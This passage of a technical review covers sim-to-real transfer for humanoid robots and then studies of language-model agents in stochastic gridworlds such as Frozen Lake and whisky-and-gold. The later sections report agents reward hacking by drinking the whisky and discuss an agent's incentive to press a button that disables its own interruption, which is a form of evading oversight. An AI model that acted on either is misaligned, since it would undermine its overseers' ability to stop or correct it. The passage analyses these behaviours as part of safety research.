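1. Train a policy in an ordinary simulator, run it on the real robot, and record the states and actions.
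2. Repeat the recorded actions in the simulator. The simulated robot drifts away from the recording because its motors and body differ from the real ones.
3. Train a network that adds a correction Δa to each action, so that the simulator's result f_sim(s, a + Δa) is as close as possible to the real result f_real(s, a).
4. Keep this network in the simulator and continue training the policy there. Then run the policy on the real robot without the correction.

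Suppose the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones. The correction weakens the simulated leg movements until the simulated robot can make only jumps that the real robot can also make. The policy then has to learn a movement that works with weaker motors. The real robot's motors are already weaker, so applying the correction there would weaken its movements further.

Gao and colleagues compared correcting the action with other corrections, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. After one second of the same actions, the two simulated bodies were 81 millimetres apart on average without correction. Tuning physical parameters such as mass reduced this to 78 millimetres, a network that corrected the predicted next state reduced it to 68, and correcting the action reduced it to 38. After a quarter of a second, correcting the action made almost no difference, since the errors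 had had little time to build up.

On the real G1, the average distance from the intended positions fell by 18% for a kick, from 61 to 50 millimetres. For a celebration that wasn't in the correction's training data, it fell by 30%, from 159 to 112 millimetres. These improvements are useful, but much of the error remained.

A lack of real data limited the result. The researchers estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded movements, but the movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The researchers therefore recorded 100 movements and corrected only the four ankle joints, where they expected a particularly large gap because of the ankle's mechanical linkage.

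They also tested whether random noise would have worked as well, again between simulators. The learned correction gave an error of 126 millimetres, while the best result with random action noise was 150 in the text and 173 in a figure caption. Corrections were largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that equal noise on every joint can't reproduce. However, the printed formula makes the noise positive at every joint, so it pushes each one in a single direction. Noise centred on zero might have done better.

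Yamamori and colleagues got little benefit from the same kind of correction on a seven-joint arm. It produced large actions that destabilised training, and the final policy did not do substantially better than one that used the motors' factory controller. However, they trained the correction on single steps of 1/60 of a second, whereas Gao and colleagues got their best policies by matching a full second at a time, so the arm experiment isn't a fair test of the method at its best.

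Yamamori and colleagues make the real motors behave like the simulated ones. A controller at each joint estimates friction and other disturbances by comparing the commanded torque with the resulting movement, then adds torque to cancel them. When the arm traced a figure of eight, its average distance from the simulated path fell from 37 millimetres with the factory controller to 1.3 millimetres. A simple controller tuned by hand reduced it to 4.7 millimetres, so most of the improvement over the factory controller didn't require the new method. The method also can't cancel disturbances that would take more torque than the motor can produce.

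### Humanoid robots in 2026

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the year's strongest result on physical transfer. It also learns a correction to the action for the G1, covers all 29 joints, and needs only 6.5 minutes of recorded walking. The network's only input for each joint is that joint's speed and distance from its target over the last 60 milliseconds, and joints with the same type of motor share one network. A network restricted in this way has much less to learn than one that bases its correction on the whole body.

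The recordings have to start from the right position in the simulator, because raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves the force between its feet and the ground. With that error, the network would learn to correct for a badly placed foot instead of for the motors. Fey and colleagues therefore use the robot's joint and motion sensors to estimate the foot position that gives the right force. In a test between two simulators, this raised the share of robots still upright after 20 seconds from 50% to 97%.

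They compared policies trained with the correction to policies trained with randomised robot properties. Both types then ran on the real G1:

| Task | Randomised robot properties | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Running at up to 2.5 m/s | Similar speed | 20% less torque |
| Running at a commanded 3.0 m/s | Motors overheat after a few seconds | Reaches 3.13 m/s |
| Pulling with a set force | Baseline | 43% less error |
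| Jumping as high as possible | Fails on landing | Lands stably, even when pushed |

The correction was learned entirely from walking data, but it also helped with running, pulling and jumping. In simulation, adding five minutes of running data made little difference. The correction probably carries over because the network models the motors, which are the same whatever the robot is doing. The tests on the real robot were small, with five runs at each speed and four trials at each force.

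The jumping result shows why a policy can get worse on the real robot as its simulated score improves. Both policies could copy a recorded jump on the real G1. The one without the correction failed only after further training for height, probably because it had learned in simulation to rely on forces that the real motors couldn't produce.

The correction doesn't cover motors that affect each other or change as they heat up. The effect of temperature is hard to learn from a few minutes of data because temperature changes slowly.

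Better motor models don't remove every cause of failure in complete tasks. *FetchMan* (2026) used only simulated experience to train a G1 to walk to an object and grasp it, and the final policy succeeded in 73.3% of attempts on the real robot. In a separate comparison, a version that commanded absolute positions instead of changes in position never completed the full task on the real robot. Neither did a version with a different image-processing network, although it had succeeded in 42% of attempts in simulation.

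*HuGo* (2026) tested policies that a language model had written as code, with a separate controller to move the joints. The best policies for two tasks succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of trials on the real G1, close to their rates in simulation. Some other policies did worse on the real robot than in simulation, mainly because of differences in contact and in how well the controller followed commands. The controller had trouble with slow walking speeds even in simulation, and more so on the real robot.

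## Language model agents under chance and failed actions

A language model agent's choices can fail to have the intended result. Things can go wrong when the model writes text, when a program turns that text into an action such as a click or a web search, or when the result comes back as more text.

### From text to action

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, divide a language model agent's policy into four parts. A template combines the latest observation and fixed instructions into a prompt. The language model writes a reply, generation settings control how random the reply is, and a parser looks for an action in the reply. If the parser finds none, a fallback rule applies, such as doing nothing or acting at random.

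The reply is random because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the program draws one. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the model would write "down" with probability 0.9 and "left" with probability 0.1 at T = 1, the probability of "left" rises to 0.19 at T = 1.5 and falls toward zero as T approaches zero. Dilkes and colleagues train at T = 1.5 so that the model explores, and test at T = 0.

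Sampling is the only source of randomness here that the designer can simply switch off. The others have counterparts in the gridworlds and robots:

| Where the gap opens | Example | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A model that nearly always picks "save" picks "delete" | Random exploration |
| Parsing | The reply names an action in the wrong format, so the program does nothing | A motor that ignores a command |
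| The tool | A search service returns an error | A slip on the ice |
| Timing | A button moves after the agent's last screenshot, and the click lands on an advertisement | A robot acting on an old observation |
| A missing reply | A payment request times out | Not seeing the whole state |

In the last case, the agent needs a belief about whether the payment went through. Suppose 5% of requests never reach the server, and the server's reply gets lost in 5% of the remaining cases. After a time-out, the probability that the payment went through is 0.0475/(0.05 + 0.0475), or 49%, so an agent that tries again will pay twice nearly half the time. It should check the account first, just as the agent on the lake should push against a wall to test the ice.

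Retrying works well when failures are independent and repeating a call does no harm. If a task needs 20 calls and each fails 2% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 67%. Allowing one retry per call raises this to 99%. But if a call fails because a website has changed, the retry will fail for the same reason.

Some agents also write several actions in one reply. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model playing Frozen Lake can answer "Left || Up" and make both moves before it sees the lake again. Such an agent is open-loop within a reply, because it cannot adjust later moves if an earlier one slips. On standard slippery ice, each move has a one-in-three chance of going in the intended direction, so only one in 27 three-move replies would have every move go as intended.

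### Frozen Lake in words

Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Frozen Lake with slipping switched off. They then tested it on both kinds of ice. The maps were random four-by-four grids in which each tile had a 0.2 chance of being a hole, and a safe path always existed. The trained scores average eight training runs:

| Model | Dry ice | Slippery ice |
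|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B trained on dry Frozen Lake | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B trained on the game Snake | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without this training | 0.38 | 0.09 |

These scores are average rewards, not success rates. Reaching the goal adds 1 and an invalid action subtracts 0.5, so a score can be negative.

Training on non-slippery ice made the model much better on slippery ice, but its score there was still 60% lower than on non-slippery ice. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to read the map and write valid replies, which help on any ice. The shortest-path policy's score fell far more on the standard map, but the random maps usually have fewer holes. No model was trained on slippery ice, so the experiment doesn't show how much practice with slips would have helped.

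Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used the standard slippery map and calculated exact probabilities instead of playing sample games. Their program asks a language model for a command in every cell the agent can reach. It fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. A model checker, which computes probabilities in systems of this kind, then finds the chance of ever falling into a hole:

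| Policy | Chance of falling in |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% |
| Gemma 3n (e4b) | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% |
| DQN, trained on the lake | 18% |

DQN's 18% matches the best policy's 3/17 risk of falling into a hole. The first four language models did about as badly as a policy that takes the shortest path as if the ice weren't slippery, which falls in 95.5% of the time. Their prompt listed the holes and gave the slip probability, but it asked for only the name of the action, which left most of them little room to work out the consequences. DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason before answering, took over four hours on the map and had the highest risk of all.

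Mistral never falls in, but it reaches only four cells. The only way to stay within four cells on this map without ever falling in is to command "up" everywhere in the top row, so it never reaches the goal either. Mistral would rank above DQN on a test that measured only falls.

Language models can also learn from a record of earlier episodes without changing their weights. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) put up to 100 past episodes into GPT-4o's prompt. With this history, the model averaged a reward of 0.66 on Frozen Lake. After 100,000 training episodes each, PPO averaged 0.67, A2C 0.62 and DQN 0.61. Without the history, or with random rewards in place of the real ones, GPT-4o never reached the goal.

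The comparison is probably unfair, because GPT-4o's games lasted only 6.4 moves on average, while PPO's lasted about 35. The shortest route takes six moves, and on standard slippery ice, six moves in a row go as commanded only about once in 729 attempts. All 12 moves in the paper's sample record went as commanded, which would happen about once in 530,000 attempts on that ice. GPT-4o therefore seems to have played on ice where it rarely or never slipped, although the prompt mentions slipping and the paper attributes some short games to it. PPO's results fit the standard slippery lake, where the best possible success rate within 100 moves is about 74%.

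GPT-4o also earned more reward when the prompt gave the agent's position as a row and column instead of a single number. Its average reward reached 1 after 32 training episodes when a small program translated "6" into "row 1, column 2", but was 0.55 at the end of training with the bare number.

"Frozen Lake" can thus refer to quite different tasks. Dilkes and colleagues say they switched slipping off for training. Chen and colleagues warn of slippery ice in their prompt but give no slip rate, and their sample reply treats the result of each of three consecutive moves as certain. A high score is evidence about how well an agent handles chance only if the paper reports the slip rate.

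### Whisky and gold with two kinds of prompt

Two studies from 2026 gave language models the whisky-and-gold task, in which Q-learning drank the whisky and Sarsa avoided it. Their results look contradictory.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models without training them on the task. The models chose one move at a time and could see their last four observations and actions. They all averaged between 43.8 and 47.9, near the estimated maximum of 45.

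Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model wrote its whole route in a single reply. Both routes went through the whisky and scored −4. After three episodes the models could reflect on the results and rewrite their instructions, after which they scored 44.

The scores differ partly because Gallego's −4 is a hidden safety score that excludes the 5 points for drinking the whisky, while Çağatan and Zhao's scores include them. Gallego's models saw a reward of 1, which is what a four-move plan earns if it collects the whisky, loses 4 points for its moves and never reaches the gold.

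The prompts also differed in whether they gave the models a reason to drink. Gallego's prompt listed W as an item worth 5 points and left out its effect, so walking through it looked like the best plan. Çağatan and Zhao's prompt showed the grid but no rewards, so a model had no reason to seek out W and could have gone around it just because it took W for a wall. In another of their tasks, Qwen3-235B-Thinking similarly got a high safety score only because it thought a tile that could shut it down was an item to collect.

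Random moves do more harm when the agent plans its whole route at once. If they push the agent off course, the rest of the plan no longer fits, and the agent gains nothing more from the episode. An agent that chose each move separately could keep trying for up to 50 steps, although 90% of the moves would still be random.

The most important difference may be that the whisky did not affect the agent's moves in Çağatan and Zhao's version. The safe route takes six moves and earns 44. The direct route takes four, so an agent that drinks the whisky and walks straight to the gold earns 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, more than the safe route allows, so it must have drunk the whisky in some games and still reached the gold quickly. A mixture of 55% direct and 45% safe routes would give this average with a standard deviation of 3.5, which fits well with the reported range of 2.9 to 3.8.

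GPT-5-mini should have averaged less than 44 after drinking the whisky if 90% of its later moves had been random. The random moves were probably missing. In the 2017 design, the whisky raises the learning program's exploration rate, but a language model has no such rate. Copying the grid without adding random moves would leave a whisky that gives 5 points and has no other effect. The paper describes the random moves but doesn't explain how its version produces them. Until that is clear, the scores near 45 are weak evidence that these models can avoid losing control of their actions.

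### Learning from a plan that failed

Gallego's models learned to avoid the whisky without finding out how it worked. Before each round of reflection, they saw their planned moves, the outcome and the reward. Because this record showed intended rather than realised actions, the bad result counted as evidence against the plan that had led to it. Claude's new instructions were to treat W, the whisky, as a wall.

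Gallego's full method adds a warning to each dangerous step, but here models that reflected on the reward alone also reached 44 after one round. Models that kept their original instructions continued to fail, even when asked to reason step by step.

A version set in software development more closely resembles working with a faulty tool. The agent must write, test and submit code. Installing a plugin gives 5 points, but from then on each action has a 90% chance of being corrupted. Both models installed the plugin and earned a visible reward of −3. After reflection they avoided it and earned 43, again even when they saw only the reward. This tests whether an agent can learn to avoid a bad tool, but not whether it can finish a job with a necessary tool that sometimes fails.

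An agent also has to recognise when a failure was only bad luck. In another of Gallego's tasks, a tile on the short route stops the agent in half of all episodes, regardless of its plan. A longer route presses a button that disables the tile. After reflection, Claude's instructions included the rule "Zero-step failures are environmental, not plan errors", and it kept taking the short route. This counts as safe behaviour in the task because pressing the button would disable a means of interrupting the agent. The reported score of 42 excludes interrupted episodes. If they counted as zero, the short route would average 21, compared with 38 for the route with the button. An agent trained only on reward would therefore have an incentive to press the button.

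Gallego also added false warnings to safe steps. When half of the safe steps triggered one, average safety performance over five gridworlds fell by 15%, although in one it fell by 59%. Performance on Whisky and gold did not change, but this is weak evidence that the models can filter noise, since the reward alone was informative enough. Under one set of instructions, an action counted as dangerous only if it had triggered warnings in at least two episodes. With three episodes, this rule would wrongly label a safe step dangerous about 3% of the time if the rate of false warnings were 10%, and half the time if it were 50%.

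### When the lava moves

The models in Çağatan and Zhao's study did much worse on a task in which they had to walk around lava whose position could change:

| Model | Whisky and gold | Moving lava |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.8 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.9 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.1 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.2 | −6.5 |

In the two games the paper shows in detail, GPT-5-mini scored 40 when it reached the goal and −55 when it stepped into the lava. If other games ended with similar scores, the two GPT models reached the goal about 22% of the time, Qwen3-235B-Thinking about half the time, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct almost never.

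The original task trains an agent on one layout and tests it on another. These models hadn't trained on any layout, so they had no old route to unlearn. In the failed game, GPT-5-mini had the right plan but lost track of its column. It concluded that it had reached the gap and moved up while still beneath the lava. The lava doesn't act by chance and the moves work as commanded, so the failure came from the model misreading a picture made of text characters.

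Reinforcement learning corrected this. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the lava task rose steadily from near the minimum. Training was less successful on an island task, where the smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering until time ran out.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

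An agent that reaches the goal half the time can look capable in a demonstration and still be useless for unattended work. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, while the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and eight attempts, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance of eight successes is only 43%. At Qwen3-235B-Thinking's estimated success rate of 51% on the lava task, the chance of eight successes is about 0.5%.

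Real attempts are often not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Chen and colleagues report two figures for Frozen Lake: the success rate of a single attempt, and the share of maps that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. If both come from the same eight attempts per map, they also limit how often all eight succeed. Let p be the first figure and q the second. The maps with at least one success then contribute an average of 8(q − p) failures per map tested. Each map that breaks a perfect record has between one and seven failures, so the share of maps with eight successes lies between

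q − 8(q − p) and q − 8(q − p)/7

or between zero and the second figure if the first is negative.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.2% | 49.2% | 0–13% |
| The same, after ordinary training | 22.1% | 30.7% | 0–21% |
| The same, after SPA training | 70.9% | 75.0% | 42–70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without this training | 68.8% | 100% | 0–64% |

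The last two models have almost the same success rate on a single attempt. GPT-OSS-20B eventually solves every map, so it is the better choice if someone can check the results and run it again. The small model after SPA fails all eight attempts on a quarter of the maps but succeeds in all eight on at least 42%. GPT-OSS-20B would succeed in all eight on only 5% of the maps if its attempts were independent and all maps were equally hard. The published figures are not enough to determine its actual share.

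Ordinary training raised the small model's single-attempt success rate by 5 points but lowered the share of maps it solved at least once by 18 points. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. The model settled on a narrow set of routes and repeated them more consistently, which didn't help on maps where those routes failed.

### Training for failed actions

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SPA, teaches the model what its moves do before training it to win. The model first plays some games, describing the current state and the state it expects next. A program replaces these descriptions with the true states, and the model learns from the corrected records before ordinary reinforcement learning begins.

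Correcting the descriptions the model learned from raised SPA's success rate from 39% to 60% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Even with the corrections, the model's predictions late in training matched the true next state only 47% of the time, although nothing in Sokoban happens by chance. SPA also teaches the model to predict a single next state, which can't represent the three possible results of a move on slippery ice.

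Training can also reduce the failures that an agent itself causes. Dilkes and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward for each invalid action and penalise badly formatted replies. They assign the whole episode's reward to the text the model wrote, so training penalises the model when the parser can't read its answer. Chen and colleagues found that removing badly formatted examples from SPA's training data made a small Llama model's later training more stable and more successful.

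Failures in the tools themselves are harder to train for, partly because of how these agents learn. Dilkes and colleagues and Çağatan and Zhao use versions of GRPO, a method that plays a group of episodes from the same start and gives each one the score

A = (C − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where C is the episode's total reward. Training then makes the replies in episodes with positive scores more likely and those in episodes with negative scores less likely. Because failures count as well as successes, GRPO avoids the mistake of copying only the lucky gambles. But dividing by the standard deviation hides how bad a rare failure is.

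Suppose a reliable tool always gives a return of 1, while a faster one gives 1.1 in 95% of episodes and −100 in the rest, for an average of about −4. Take a group of four episodes, two with each tool, where each episode's score is its return minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. There is a 90% chance that nothing fails, in which case the fast episodes score +1 each and the reliable ones −1 each. If one fast episode fails, it scores −1.73 and the other three score about +0.58 each, so the two fast episodes total only −1.15. Over many groups, the fast tool's total averages about +1.7, so training favours it even though its occasional failures make its average return much lower.

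With 50 episodes of each tool in a group, most groups contain a failure, and the fast tool's average total becomes negative. Çağatan and Zhao used groups of four. A developer who adds rare but serious tool failures to training may therefore need larger groups, or scores that aren't divided by the standard deviation, for the agent to learn to avoid those failures.

Experiments that added faults to training have had mixed results. Training with noise made ARPO's desktop agents slightly worse and made little difference to those trained with ENVS. *Learning to Act under Noise*, which increased the noise gradually, had more encouraging results.
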